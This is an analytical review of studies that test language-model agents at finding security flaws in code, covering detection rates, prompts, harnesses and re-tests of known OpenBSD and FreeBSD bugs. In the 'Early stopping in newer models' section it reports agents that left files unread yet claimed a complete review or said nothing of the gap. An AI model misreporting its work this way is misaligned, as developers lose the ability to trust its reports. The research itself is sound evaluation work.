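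Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at telling vulnerable code from patched code, but the published figures support this less well than they seem to. Precision was around 50% for every method, and at that precision the F1 scores imply that plain GPT-4o flagged about 97% of the flawed functions and the agent about 68%. A reviewer that flagged 68% of all functions at random would get 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22%, of the pairs right, which is more than the agent did. Correct pairs also have to be weighed against pairs judged backwards, which they say usually became more common as correct ones did. The agents clearly flagged fewer functions, but with precision so close to 50%, any improvement in their judgement must have been small.

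Some of the agents' lead also seems to come from reasoning, because their format makes them write down their thoughts and the basic prompt for the other set-ups does not. When GPT-4o was given fixed callers and callees and told to work step by step, it came within half a point of the agent on pairs. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent still led by 12 points, so the freedom to look things up may have helped the weaker model more.

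Fixed context made little consistent difference compared with the function alone. Similar wording is a crude guide to which functions matter, and Yildiz and colleagues think the extra code may have added noise. They did not record how many of the flaws depend on other functions. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) later tested several methods on JitVul with the same kind of fixed context. All of them scored lower than on single functions from PrimeVul, but the two datasets contain different samples.

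When a model can look up code, its own choices determine how much context it sees. The GPT-4o agent usually made one to three tool calls. GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.85 calls on vulnerable functions and 1.79 on patched ones, even though the two versions of a function are nearly identical. Its verdicts on the two versions are therefore hard to compare, because the reviews may have covered quite different code. Both models are old, and a 2026 agent may search much better, but the same difficulty applies to it.

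### Where the flaw sits in a long file

Even when the relevant code is in the context window, its position can affect whether a model finds the flaw. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, on three common web flaws: cross-site scripting, SQL injection and path traversal. On 794 real files, the models found fewer flaws when the files were longer and when the flaws were further down.

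Long files may differ from short ones in ways other than length, so the researchers also tested the same flawed code in files of different lengths. They took five flaws of each type, put each into a block of about 500 characters, and moved the block in 500-character steps through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other code from the same project. They repeated every test five times.

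In the larger files, models detected the flaw less often the closer it was to the end, and its position had a stronger effect than file size. This differs from the "lost in the middle" pattern known from other tasks, where models overlook the middle of a long text but use both ends. The largest file was a twentieth of the roughly 500,000 characters GPT-4o can take in, so the context window limit did not cause the drop, at least for that model.

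When the models gave a wrong location in a large file, it was usually near the top. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look there because most real flaws in their data lie within the first 10,000 characters of a file. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt called for one faulty line, so a model that reported the first suspicious line would do worse the more code there was before the real flaw.

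The effect of position may be limited to long inputs. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found no significant effect of position within single functions, and models detected flaws more often in longer functions. CPRVul's accuracy was 1.5 to 3.2 points higher when the selected context came after the function than when it came before it or appeared inside it as comments.

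Sovrano and colleagues also tried cutting files into pieces of between 500 and 6,500 characters. With the best size for each model and flaw type, recall rose by an average of 37% in relative terms. GPT-4o's recall on cross-site scripting, for example, rose from 31% to 41%. These gains overstate the method's benefit because the best size was chosen after seeing the results, and splitting a file gives the model more chances to name the right line. Precision fell, mostly because the cuts removed code that the model needed. For instance, all six models flagged a database query built from user input because the code that made the input safe was in another piece.

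Each flaw in the relocation test fit in a short block, so the researchers moved all its important parts together, without varying the distance between the facts a reviewer must combine. For a multi-step flaw such as the one in OpenBSD, that distance may matter more than the flaw's position in the file.

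## Trials of complete review set-ups on production code

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the protocol and used public flaws, often one function at a time. A company choosing a reviewer needs to know how well a complete set-up works on its own code. In late 2026, engineers at Airbnb and researchers at the investment firm Georgian each published a trial that comes closer to measuring this. Their reviewers could use tools and read a whole repository, and the models are unlikely to have read about the flaws in training. But several parts of the protocol often changed together, which makes it harder to say what caused a difference.

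### How Airbnb built its answer key

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on flaws that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. Some came from outsiders who report flaws for a reward, some from security firms that Airbnb hired to test its systems, and the rest from its own engineers. Each flaw had a ticket describing it and a pull request that fixed it.

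Each flaw in the answer key had to be in the code just before the team merged its fix and gone just after. To check this, the researchers had a language model look for each flaw in both versions of the repository, and kept only the flaws it detected in the earlier version but not in the later one. This left 49 flaws for repository reviews, in which the reviewer received the last version before the fix.

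To test pull-request reviews, they also needed to know which pull request had introduced each flaw, but the tickets did not record this. A model worked back from each fix through the project's history and proposed candidates. One of the authors checked these by hand and confirmed 40.

Both steps probably removed hard cases. The pull-request set leaves out flaws that took several changes to introduce. For example, one pull request may add vulnerable code that is switched off, and a later one may switch it on. These are multi-step flaws whose steps are spread over time as well as across files. The repository set leaves out any flaw that a language model could not detect even when given the ticket. Detection rates across all the flaws Airbnb had fixed would probably be lower than the published rates.

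### Two tasks with two prompts

The reviewer was an agent with up to 60 turns to read files, list directories and search file names. It never saw the ticket and was not told that the code contained a flaw. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the ticket and decided whether acting on them would have largely fixed the problem.

For pull requests, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used Airbnb's production prompt word for word. Under this prompt, the reviewer must report only problems that the change introduces, leave out listed kinds of finding, and miss a theoretical issue rather than produce noise. Under the repository prompt, the reviewer must do a full audit by mapping the entry points, tracing user input to dangerous operations, and verifying that every entry point has a working authorisation check. The repository prompt also contains worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. Under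 both prompts, the reviewer had to drop any finding in which its confidence was below 0.7.

The table gives the detection rate with its 95% confidence interval, first with the original prompts and then after an attempt to improve them.

| Model | 40 pull requests, original | 49 repositories, original | Pull requests, revised | Repositories, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) | 67.3% (53.4–78.8) |
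| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2) | 30.0% (18.1–45.4) | 69.4% (55.5–80.5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7) | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 44.9% (31.9–58.7) |

With the original prompts, all three models found a larger share of the flaws in repository reviews, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 39 for Sonnet and 19 for Opus. Sonnet is the only model whose two intervals do not overlap. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri write that Opus went from 18% to 45%, but the 45% comes from the revised prompt. With the original prompt, Opus went from 17.5% to 36.7%.

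The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.5 doing best on pull requests and Sonnet on repositories, although Sonnet's lead was not significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only difference between models that remained significant was GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests. All three models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

The higher repository scores do not show that seeing more code helps, because the prompt, the task and the set of flaws also changed. The reviewer also started its repository review from a list of files to audit. The paper at one point calls these modified files but does not say what modified them. If they are the files that the fix changed, the reviewer had a strong hint about where to look, and the test was closer to inspecting a few suspicious files than to searching a code base. Running both prompts on the same flaws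 from the same starting point would have separated some of these effects.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A finding that matches no ticket may be a real flaw that nobody has reported, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall. In earlier experiments, higher recall usually came with almost as many extra false alarms, and the same could be true here. When Sonnet missed the known flaw in a repository review, it still reported five other problems on average. In one case the ticket described a leak of private messages, and Sonnet reported eight findings about missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri treat such findings as real flaws that the score does not count, but they did not check them. Some may well be real, but plausible false alarms would have produced the same results.

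### Where the pull-request reviews stopped

The researchers kept a trace of every tool call and response in each review so they could see what the reviewers did before missing a flaw. The paper does not say whether the traces come from before or after the prompts changed.

| Model | Tool calls per pull-request review | Tool calls per repository review | Missed pull requests with no finding at all |
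|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2 | 23.5 | 74% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 45.6 | 74% |
| Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 90% |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri define early stopping as missing a flaw after fewer than five tool calls. Opus did this on 21 of the 31 pull requests they count as its misses. Of all 40 pull requests, Opus reviewed 12 without making a tool call, returning an empty list after seeing only the changed lines. Most of these 12 were small changes, such as a one-line edit or a new setting, where the danger is usually in code outside the change. In repository reviews, no model stopped early on more than 7% of its misses.

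The limit of 60 turns cannot explain this, because Opus used so few of them. Step limits can matter in penetration testing, though. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, reported that Opus 4.7 looked worse than its predecessor with a fixed number of steps but better with a fixed number of tokens, because it did less in each step.

Early stopping doesn't explain the flaws missed by Sonnet, which averaged 25 tool calls per pull request and still reported nothing on most of the pull requests where it missed the flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think the most plausible reason is the prompt, which tells the reviewer not to report a suspected flaw unless it can confirm every step. If they are right, the instruction would hurt detection of multi-step flaws most, since those are the hardest to confirm in full. They did not test this by removing the instruction, and GPT-5.5 found more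 flaws under the same prompt, so the model matters as well.

They also read the reviews of flaws that GPT-5.5 caught and Sonnet missed. In some, Sonnet identified a risky pattern but stopped when it found a nearby safeguard, such as an authorisation annotation on a neighbouring method, without checking that the safeguard covered the relevant path. This resembles the false assurances that Liu and Gao planted in an analyser's notes, except that Sonnet produced the assurance itself.

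In other cases, Sonnet saw the problem but did not work out what it meant. Both models read code in which a caller could get around an authorisation check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional way of writing the code, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. The paper does not count how often either pattern occurred, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the models the two patterns explain.

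GPT-5.5 also had weaknesses in the repository reviews. It sometimes spent its turns on neighbouring files with no bearing on security. In three cases it read a file containing a well-known unsafe YAML-loading call and reported nothing, while Sonnet found such calls reliably. That flaw is recognisable from one line, so a model that is better at finishing a chain of reasoning can still miss a simple pattern.

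All three models consistently missed flaws in which user input passes through several services before it reaches a dangerous operation. They also missed flaws in business logic and flaws that depend on facts outside the code, such as which fields in a response are for internal use only. More reasoning would not help a reviewer find the last kind without those facts.

### Early stopping in newer models

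Other models have behaved like Opus 4.7. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, on five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files with planted defects. Three of the tasks involved code, and the files always fitted in the model's context window.

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if a single distinctive line from it appeared in a tool's output. Opus 5 opened every file in 39% of its runs, GPT-5.6 sol in 41% and Fable 5 in 47%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

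The second group includes runs in which the agent had read only some of the necessary lines, which is how a reviewer would miss a multi-step flaw. The 83.2% is probably higher than it would be for real flaws, because Smyth and colleagues built the repositories themselves and kept only defects that a model reported when it received just the relevant files.

A developer usually can't tell from the final report that a review was incomplete. In 80.4% of the runs with unopened files, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents increased the share of complete reviews in both the Claude and GPT families. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still did not disclose the gap. The log of tool calls is a better record of what an agent has read than the agent's own report.

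### An attempt to improve the prompts automatically

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested whether rewording the prompt would help a reviewer find more flaws. They used a technique based on OPRO, in which one language model rewrites the instructions for another. They gave GPT-5.5 the current prompt, the traces of reviews that had missed a flaw, and the tickets for those flaws, and asked it for targeted changes to the prompt. They then repeated the reviews with the revised prompt.

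On pull requests, GPT-5.5 found two more flaws than before, Sonnet found one fewer and Opus found the same number. On repositories, GPT-5.5 found three more, Opus four more and Sonnet one fewer. None of the gains was significant. With only 40 pull requests, GPT-5.5 would have had to go from 21 detections to about 30 for its gain to be significant under the test they used, and it reached 23. They ran each configuration once and acknowledge that two runs of the same prompt could easily differ by a few flaws.

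Even a large gain would have been hard to interpret. The model that rewrote the prompt had read the tickets, and the researchers tested the new prompt on the same flaws because they had none in reserve. The model could therefore have raised the score by describing those flaws in the prompt. The researchers stopped after one round for this reason, which also left little chance to correct a poor revision. Since the model had so much help, I would have expected a bigger improvement if wording were the main obstacle. But the paper does not show the revised prompts, which may have kept the instruction to avoid noise.

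### The same model in two harnesses

A larger trial supports the idea that reporting rules affect how reviewers fail. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced or failed to remove a flaw in nine open-source projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change with access to the repository, and a review counted as a detection only if it explained the flaw's actual cause. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6.

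Opus 5.5 missed 69 flaws but returned an empty report for only six of them. In 84% of its misses, it reported a different problem in a file involved in the flaw. Its prompt asked for each plausible failure and did not require a complete exploit. In Airbnb's trial, the prompt told the reviewer to avoid noise, and Opus 4.7 reported nothing in 90% of its misses. The two trials also used different models and code, so the prompt may explain only part of the difference.

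This trial also comes close to measuring the effect of multiple steps. For each flaw, Yang and colleagues listed the files that someone must read to understand its cause. Across the eight models, recall was 69.6% for flaws with one such file and 38.5% for flaws with five or more. The gap persisted among changes of similar size. In one example, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect a different kind of table number. An unedited caller still passed the old kind, so a reviewer that reads only the changed lines cannot see the mismatch.

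Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models in harnesses built for security work, keeping the model and its reasoning effort the same. Costs are averages for GPT-5.6 sol and medians for Opus 5.5.

| Model and harness | Recall | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, general coding harness | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, OpenAI's Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 |
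| Opus 5.5, general coding harness | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 |

The Opus rows cover the 260 changes that the Defending Code harness completed. Both specialised harnesses cost far more than the general one, but one raised recall and the other lowered it. Codex Security lost detections mostly because it reported nothing, as it did for 21 of the 31 flaws that the same model had found only in the general harness. The test covers only one mode of Codex Security, a static scan of the change without long builds or tests, so it leaves out the product's confirmation step.

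In both comparisons, recall was higher when there were more findings. Defending Code found six flaws that no model had found in a general harness, but the six reports that caught them each contained between 14 and 32 findings. A developer who read only the first finding would have caught at most 54.6% of the flaws with either Opus set-up. The trial does not measure precision, so it can't show whether Defending Code made the reviewer better at recognising flaws or only made it report more findings. Defending Code did catch all ten flaws that involve the timing of concurrent operations, while no model in a general harness caught more than six of them.

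### Georgian's search for flaws nobody had reported

To measure precision, researchers have to check what the reviewers report, including findings that match no known flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* for one production system, an open-source gateway that passes requests to language-model providers. They call it Conduit and withhold its real name because some of its flaws remain unpatched. The flaws were not public at the time of the reviews, though the code may have been in the models' training data.

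Galea Curmi and Wilde used deepsec, an open-source harness. According to Vercel's *Introducing deepsec*, it first uses text patterns to pick out security-sensitive files, then has agents investigate each one, and finally runs agents again to try to remove false alarms. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings in this last stage. They then merged reports of the same flaw, had a model from another family review the new flaws, and required a working demonstration before counting one as confirmed.

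They tested 24 configurations twice each on about 150 files. Each configuration was a model together with the agent software that ran it. Together, the runs found 265 distinct security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs. (The match with Yang and colleagues' 265 cases is a coincidence.) The table shows ten of the configurations.

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False-report rate | Cost per confirmed flaw | Agreement between runs |
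|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 | 0.56 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 | 0.46 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 | 0.48 |
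| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 | 0.83 |

The false-report rate is the share of a model's final reports that later checks rejected or could not settle. It corresponds to one minus precision, not to the false-positive rate, which would require knowing how much of the code is sound. The false-report rate ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, and eight of the 24 configurations fell within Vercel's own estimate of 10% to 20% for deepsec.

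Even at the worst of these figures, about two in three reports were right, compared with only about half of the flags in the single-function experiments. The two results are not directly comparable, because Georgian's reviewers could read the surrounding code and discard their own weak findings, and did not have to judge pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

The cost figures are rough because they mix actual charges with estimates from list prices and leave out the cost of confirming the findings. Still, GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws per run than GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost per flaw, and billing differences alone would not easily explain so large a gap. The severity ratings are less reliable than the counts. The reviewers rated 91 of the 265 flaws critical or high, but Galea Curmi and Wilde say maintainers' feedback suggests that models typically overstate severity.

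The self-check lowers the false-report rate but also lowers recall somewhat. Galea Curmi and Wilde audited 24 runs by 12 models and looked at 1,232 reports that the models had produced and then rejected. On later review, 680 of these were judged correct. Some duplicated a finding that the model had kept, but the runs still lost 455 confirmed defects, about a tenth of what they had found. This count includes both security flaws and ordinary bugs.

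Models with similar false-report rates lost very different shares of their real defects to the self-check. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest false-report rate, 5.5%, but its self-check discarded about 23% of the real defects it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 5.9% and discarded about 2%. DeepSeek seems to have reached its low rate partly through a strict self-check, while GPT-5.6 Sol was better at distinguishing its correct findings from its false ones.

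### The prompt and the call graph

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran a second experiment on four of the models to find out how much the instructions and added information matter. They kept the file selection and the self-check the same and changed what the reviewer received while it investigated.

The minimal prompt was a short paragraph asking for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt, deepsec's own, added a severity scale, 27 categories of flaw, guidance on subtle ways to bypass authorisation, and a list of safeguards to check before reporting anything. In the main comparison, the reviewer also received a call graph from the static analyser CodeQL, with hints about where user input enters and where dangerous operations happen.

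They scored each flaw from 2 to 5 by severity and compared the totals. Replacing the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt and the call graph raised the total by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models. They conclude that context helps less as models get better.

That comparison changes the prompt and the context at once. Changing each separately leads to a different conclusion. The next table gives confirmed flaws per run, with the false-report rate and cost per run in brackets.

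| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%, $99.70) | 86.5 (6.5%, $108.20) | 80.0 (5.3%, $107.30) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%, $6.40) | 91.5 (11.2%, $19.90) | 87.0 (18.3%, $5.10) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%, $13.30) | 71.5 (28.4%, $70.80) | 42.0 (29.4%, $24.10) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%, $0.12) | 21.0 (20.8%, $0.22) | 25.5 (32.9%, $0.25) |

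The engineered prompt alone raised the number of confirmed flaws for all four models. Adding the call graph helped Gemma but reduced the number of flaws the other three found. On these figures, most of the headline benefit reported for the whole package came from the prompt.

For every model except GLM, the engineered prompt also lowered the false-report rate. Few wording changes in the earlier experiments improved both detection and false reports. One likely reason is that this prompt lists things to look for and safeguards to check, while a warning about breaches only describes a danger. The setting probably matters too, because an agent with a whole repository can find more flaws by reading more code, while a model given one function can only change its verdict.

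The costs raise doubts about the results for two of the models, though. Galea Curmi and Wilde reused the engineered-prompt results from their 24-configuration study rather than rerunning that prompt alongside the others. GLM's runs cost about $71 with that prompt alone but $24 with a call graph added, although adding text should make a run more expensive. Composer's cost fell from $20 to $5. Runs with other kinds of context were also cheaper. With five further additions to the engineered prompt, GLM found between 31.5 and 40.5 flaws for $13 to $15 a run, which is close to its results with the minimal prompt.

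I doubt that every kind of added context would cancel most of the engineered prompt's benefit. More likely, the borrowed runs differed in some other way, perhaps in how long the agent worked. If so, the results for GLM and Composer are weak evidence that a call graph does harm, and equally weak evidence that the engineered prompt accounts for the 41 and 19 extra flaws they found. GPT-5.5 and Gemma show no such jump in cost. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.5 found 6.5 more flaws and Gemma found 8 more. Adding the call graph then lowered GPT-5.5's count by 6.5 and raised Gemma's by 4.5.

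The trend from weak to strong models also depends on the choice of graph and on how gains are measured. The researchers had chosen the CodeQL graph as their main test in advance, but they also tried a call graph from another tool, Trailmark. Compared with the minimal prompt, the Trailmark version raised the number of confirmed flaws by 77% for Gemma, 33% for GLM, 1% for Composer and 14% for GPT-5.5, so the strongest model gained more than the second strongest. Percentages also favour models that start with few confirmed flaws. In absolute terms, the CodeQL version helped Composer most, adding 14.5 flaws, compared with 12.5 for Gemma and 11.5 for GLM.

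Differences between runs of the same set-up are larger than most of these effects. With the minimal prompt, GLM found 36 flaws in its first run and 25 in its second. With the engineered prompt and CodeQL graph, it found 29 and then 55. The prompt and graph would appear to reduce the number of flaws found if only the first runs were compared, and to more than double it if only the second runs were. With the same additions, GPT-5.5 found ten fewer flaws than with the minimal prompt in the first run and ten more in the second.

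Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the package on 21 C and C++ files, each containing a publicly known flaw. Each of the four models found one or two more flaws with the call graph than without it. This fits their conclusion that context helps, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In another version, the reviewer received a small part of the graph and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files but found fewer flaws per run (77.5) than when it received the whole Trailmark graph at the start (91.0). Gemma used the tool in only three of 32 batches in each run. Whether a lookup tool helps therefore depends partly on whether the model uses it, as with the GPT-4o agents that Yildiz and colleagues tested.

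None of these results separates multi-step flaws from the rest. Galea Curmi and Wilde do report that the call graph led to fewer shallow findings, such as secrets written to a log, and more that required the reviewer to trace a caller's input to an outgoing network request. A call graph ought to help with such tracing, but they give no counts for this change.

### How far two runs agree

The variation between runs matters to anyone who plans to run a reviewer only once. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured agreement as the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either run. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, including 82 that it found in both. It found 160 distinct flaws in total, so its agreement was 82/160, or 0.51.

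Agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 across the 24 configurations, and was above 0.62 only for Gemma, which found about 20 flaws each time. Depending on the configuration, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the flaws found in both runs combined. Some of the disagreement arose because a few configurations changed between runs. Opus 4.8, for example, found 35 flaws at high reasoning effort and then 64 at maximum effort. But GPT-5.5 kept the same settings, and only 62 of the 111 flaws it found appeared in both runs.

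Changing the model helped as well. No configuration found more than GLM-5.3's 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%), and 38 flaws were found by only one model. Later reviews of the same code, including the context experiment, confirmed 65 more security flaws and ordinary bugs that none of the 48 original runs had reported.

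## Case reports: known flaws reviewed again under different conditions

Two of the flaws that Anthropic published in April 2026 soon became informal test cases. One is in OpenBSD's handling of TCP acknowledgements, and the other, CVE-2026-4747, is in the code that checks credentials for FreeBSD's network file server. Security companies and researchers gave the same code to other models, sometimes as a directory and sometimes as a single file or function, and reported very different results. Because the flaws stay the same, these reports show how much the results depend on the protocol, although two flaws are too few to represent flaws in general.

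The FreeBSD flaw is the simpler of the two. A function rebuilds a message header in a 128-byte buffer. Fixed fields fill 32 bytes, and the function copies the sender's credentials into the remaining 96 without checking that they fit. Code elsewhere allows credentials up to 400 bytes long. A reader can spot the missing check from a few nearby lines, so this is close to a pattern flaw.

Memorization is less of a worry here than with PrimeVul. OpenBSD issued its patch on 25 March 2026, and according to AISLE, FreeBSD published its advisory the next day. Most of the models people tried in April had probably finished training by then.

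### How Anthropic found the two flaws

Carlini and colleagues used the same harness for both. Claude Mythos Preview rated each file: one that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents started with the highest-rated files, each concentrating on a different one. The agent that checked their reports also removed minor problems that would affect almost nobody. People still shaped the search, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post critical of Anthropic, which says Carlini wrote the harness and built the FreeBSD environment himself.

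The roughly 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. For FreeBSD, they report that the model spent several hours on hundreds of files, but they don't give the number of runs.

The thousand attempts were spread over different files, so perhaps only a few started with the one containing the OpenBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many did, or how many of those found the flaw. The success rate on that file is therefore unknown, so it shouldn't be read as one in a thousand or used as a baseline for another model's misses.

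### The isolated function, before and after the fix

AISLE, where Stanislav Fort is chief scientist, sells a system that finds and fixes flaws. Fort tested eight models, most of them small, and all eight found the overflow in the FreeBSD function. He had first told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length of the credentials comes from the incoming packet. Each model had a single call and no tools. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

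He then gave the same models the OpenBSD function and graded their answers.

| Model | Missing lower bound | Wraparound | Null pointer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | Yes | Implied | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Partly | Yes | Yes | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | No | Yes | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | Dismissed | Yes | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | Partly | Partly | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | No | No | No | C |
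| Codestral 2508 | No | No | No | D |
| Qwen3 32B | No | No | No | F |

The middle grades are generous. Gemma earned a B+ for the null pointer alone. Fort himself counts only the top two as successes.

The prompts also helped the models. Fort says they often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. The wraparound hint supplies the fact that connects the others. Even so, five of the eight models did not use it, and Qwen3's answer was that the code was "robust to such scenarios".

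After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the patched FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the patched version in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the patched version every time, Codestral twice, Qwen3 once and GPT-OSS-120b never. In total, 18 of the 30 flags were correct, a precision of 60%.

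Fort suspects that the prompt had partly led the models to look for a flaw, so eight detections out of eight are weaker evidence of understanding than they first seemed. The models usually argued that the length could be negative and get past the check added by the patch. But FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned number in a different file, and Fort adds that the rules of C would make the check work even for a signed one. The patched function was in one sense harder to judge than the original, because clearing it required a fact or a language rule that was not in the code shown, while finding the original flaw only required noticing a missing check.

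### The whole file and the single function

Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, published its own test, *Needles and haystacks*, on 17 April 2026. The company ran Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the single function, with a prompt that was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file".

Its headline finding is that none of the five models finds either flaw "without extremely revealing hints", but this depends heavily on the pass mark. For full marks on OpenBSD, an answer had to identify the right function as its main finding and name all three components in the table above. For full marks on FreeBSD, it had to mention the 400-byte limit or the resulting 304-byte overflow. The next table shows how many of Semgrep's runs met each of three pass marks, out of 40 runs in each column.

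| Pass mark | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Right function is the main finding | 1 | 32 | 2 | 35 |
| Right function appears at all | 11 | 32 | 10 | 35 |

The zero for FreeBSD functions is misleading. The 400-byte limit is set outside the function, so a model that saw only the function needed outside knowledge to get full marks. A developer can fix the flaw without that number, but Semgrep's scale has no grade for an answer that identifies the missing length check without mentioning the limit. Semgrep itself reports that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the nature of the bug when shown only the function.

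Strict scoring is easier to defend for OpenBSD, because the models named some components of the flaw far more often than others. In the 40 function runs, they mentioned the missing lower bound 32 times and the null pointer 29 times, but the wraparound only 4 times. One of those four answers, from DeepSeek R1, concluded that the code was safe. Without the wraparound, the missing check looks harmless and the null pointer looks unreachable, so most of these answers listed two suspicious places without explaining why they were dangerous together, as we would expect from models that fail on a multi-step flaw. However, a developer who added both missing checks because of such an answer would have written much the same patch as OpenBSD did.

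The difference between showing a model the whole file and showing it only the function holds under any reasonable scoring. Some of the difference is automatic, since a model that sees only one function can hardly make a different one its main finding. But Opus 4.6 named both the missing bound and the null pointer in all eight function runs and missed the flaw in all eight whole-file runs. A split that complete would occur by chance about once in 6,000 times. Extra code usually made a much smaller difference in the experiments that averaged over hundreds of functions.

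Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in every function run too, so narrowing the code did nothing for it.

On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight runs, but each time it reported something else first. Semgrep counted the correct findings as secondary. A tool that shows developers every finding would have shown the flaw below the wrong finding.

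Eight runs is also a small sample. A model with a 30% chance of finding a flaw in each run would still miss it in all eight about 6% of the time. Opus 4.6's eight misses are therefore good evidence that this protocol is unreliable, but they don't indicate that the model would fail in a search as large as Anthropic's.

### Splitting the file without knowing the answer

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (April 2026), another vendor, Vidoc Security, used an open-source coding agent to give Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the file containing each flaw. The model itself first planned how to split the file, and then a separate agent reviewed each piece and could open any other file in the project. One plan divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, and the flawed function was the 30th.

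The table lists these results alongside Semgrep's. For Semgrep, a run counts if the right function was the main finding. For OpenBSD, the answer must also have named at least two of the three components. Vidoc Security's "exact" grade requires the answer to identify the same core flaw or an equivalent root cause.

| Model and flaw | Function only (Semgrep) | Whole file at once (Semgrep) | File in pieces (Vidoc Security) |
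|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

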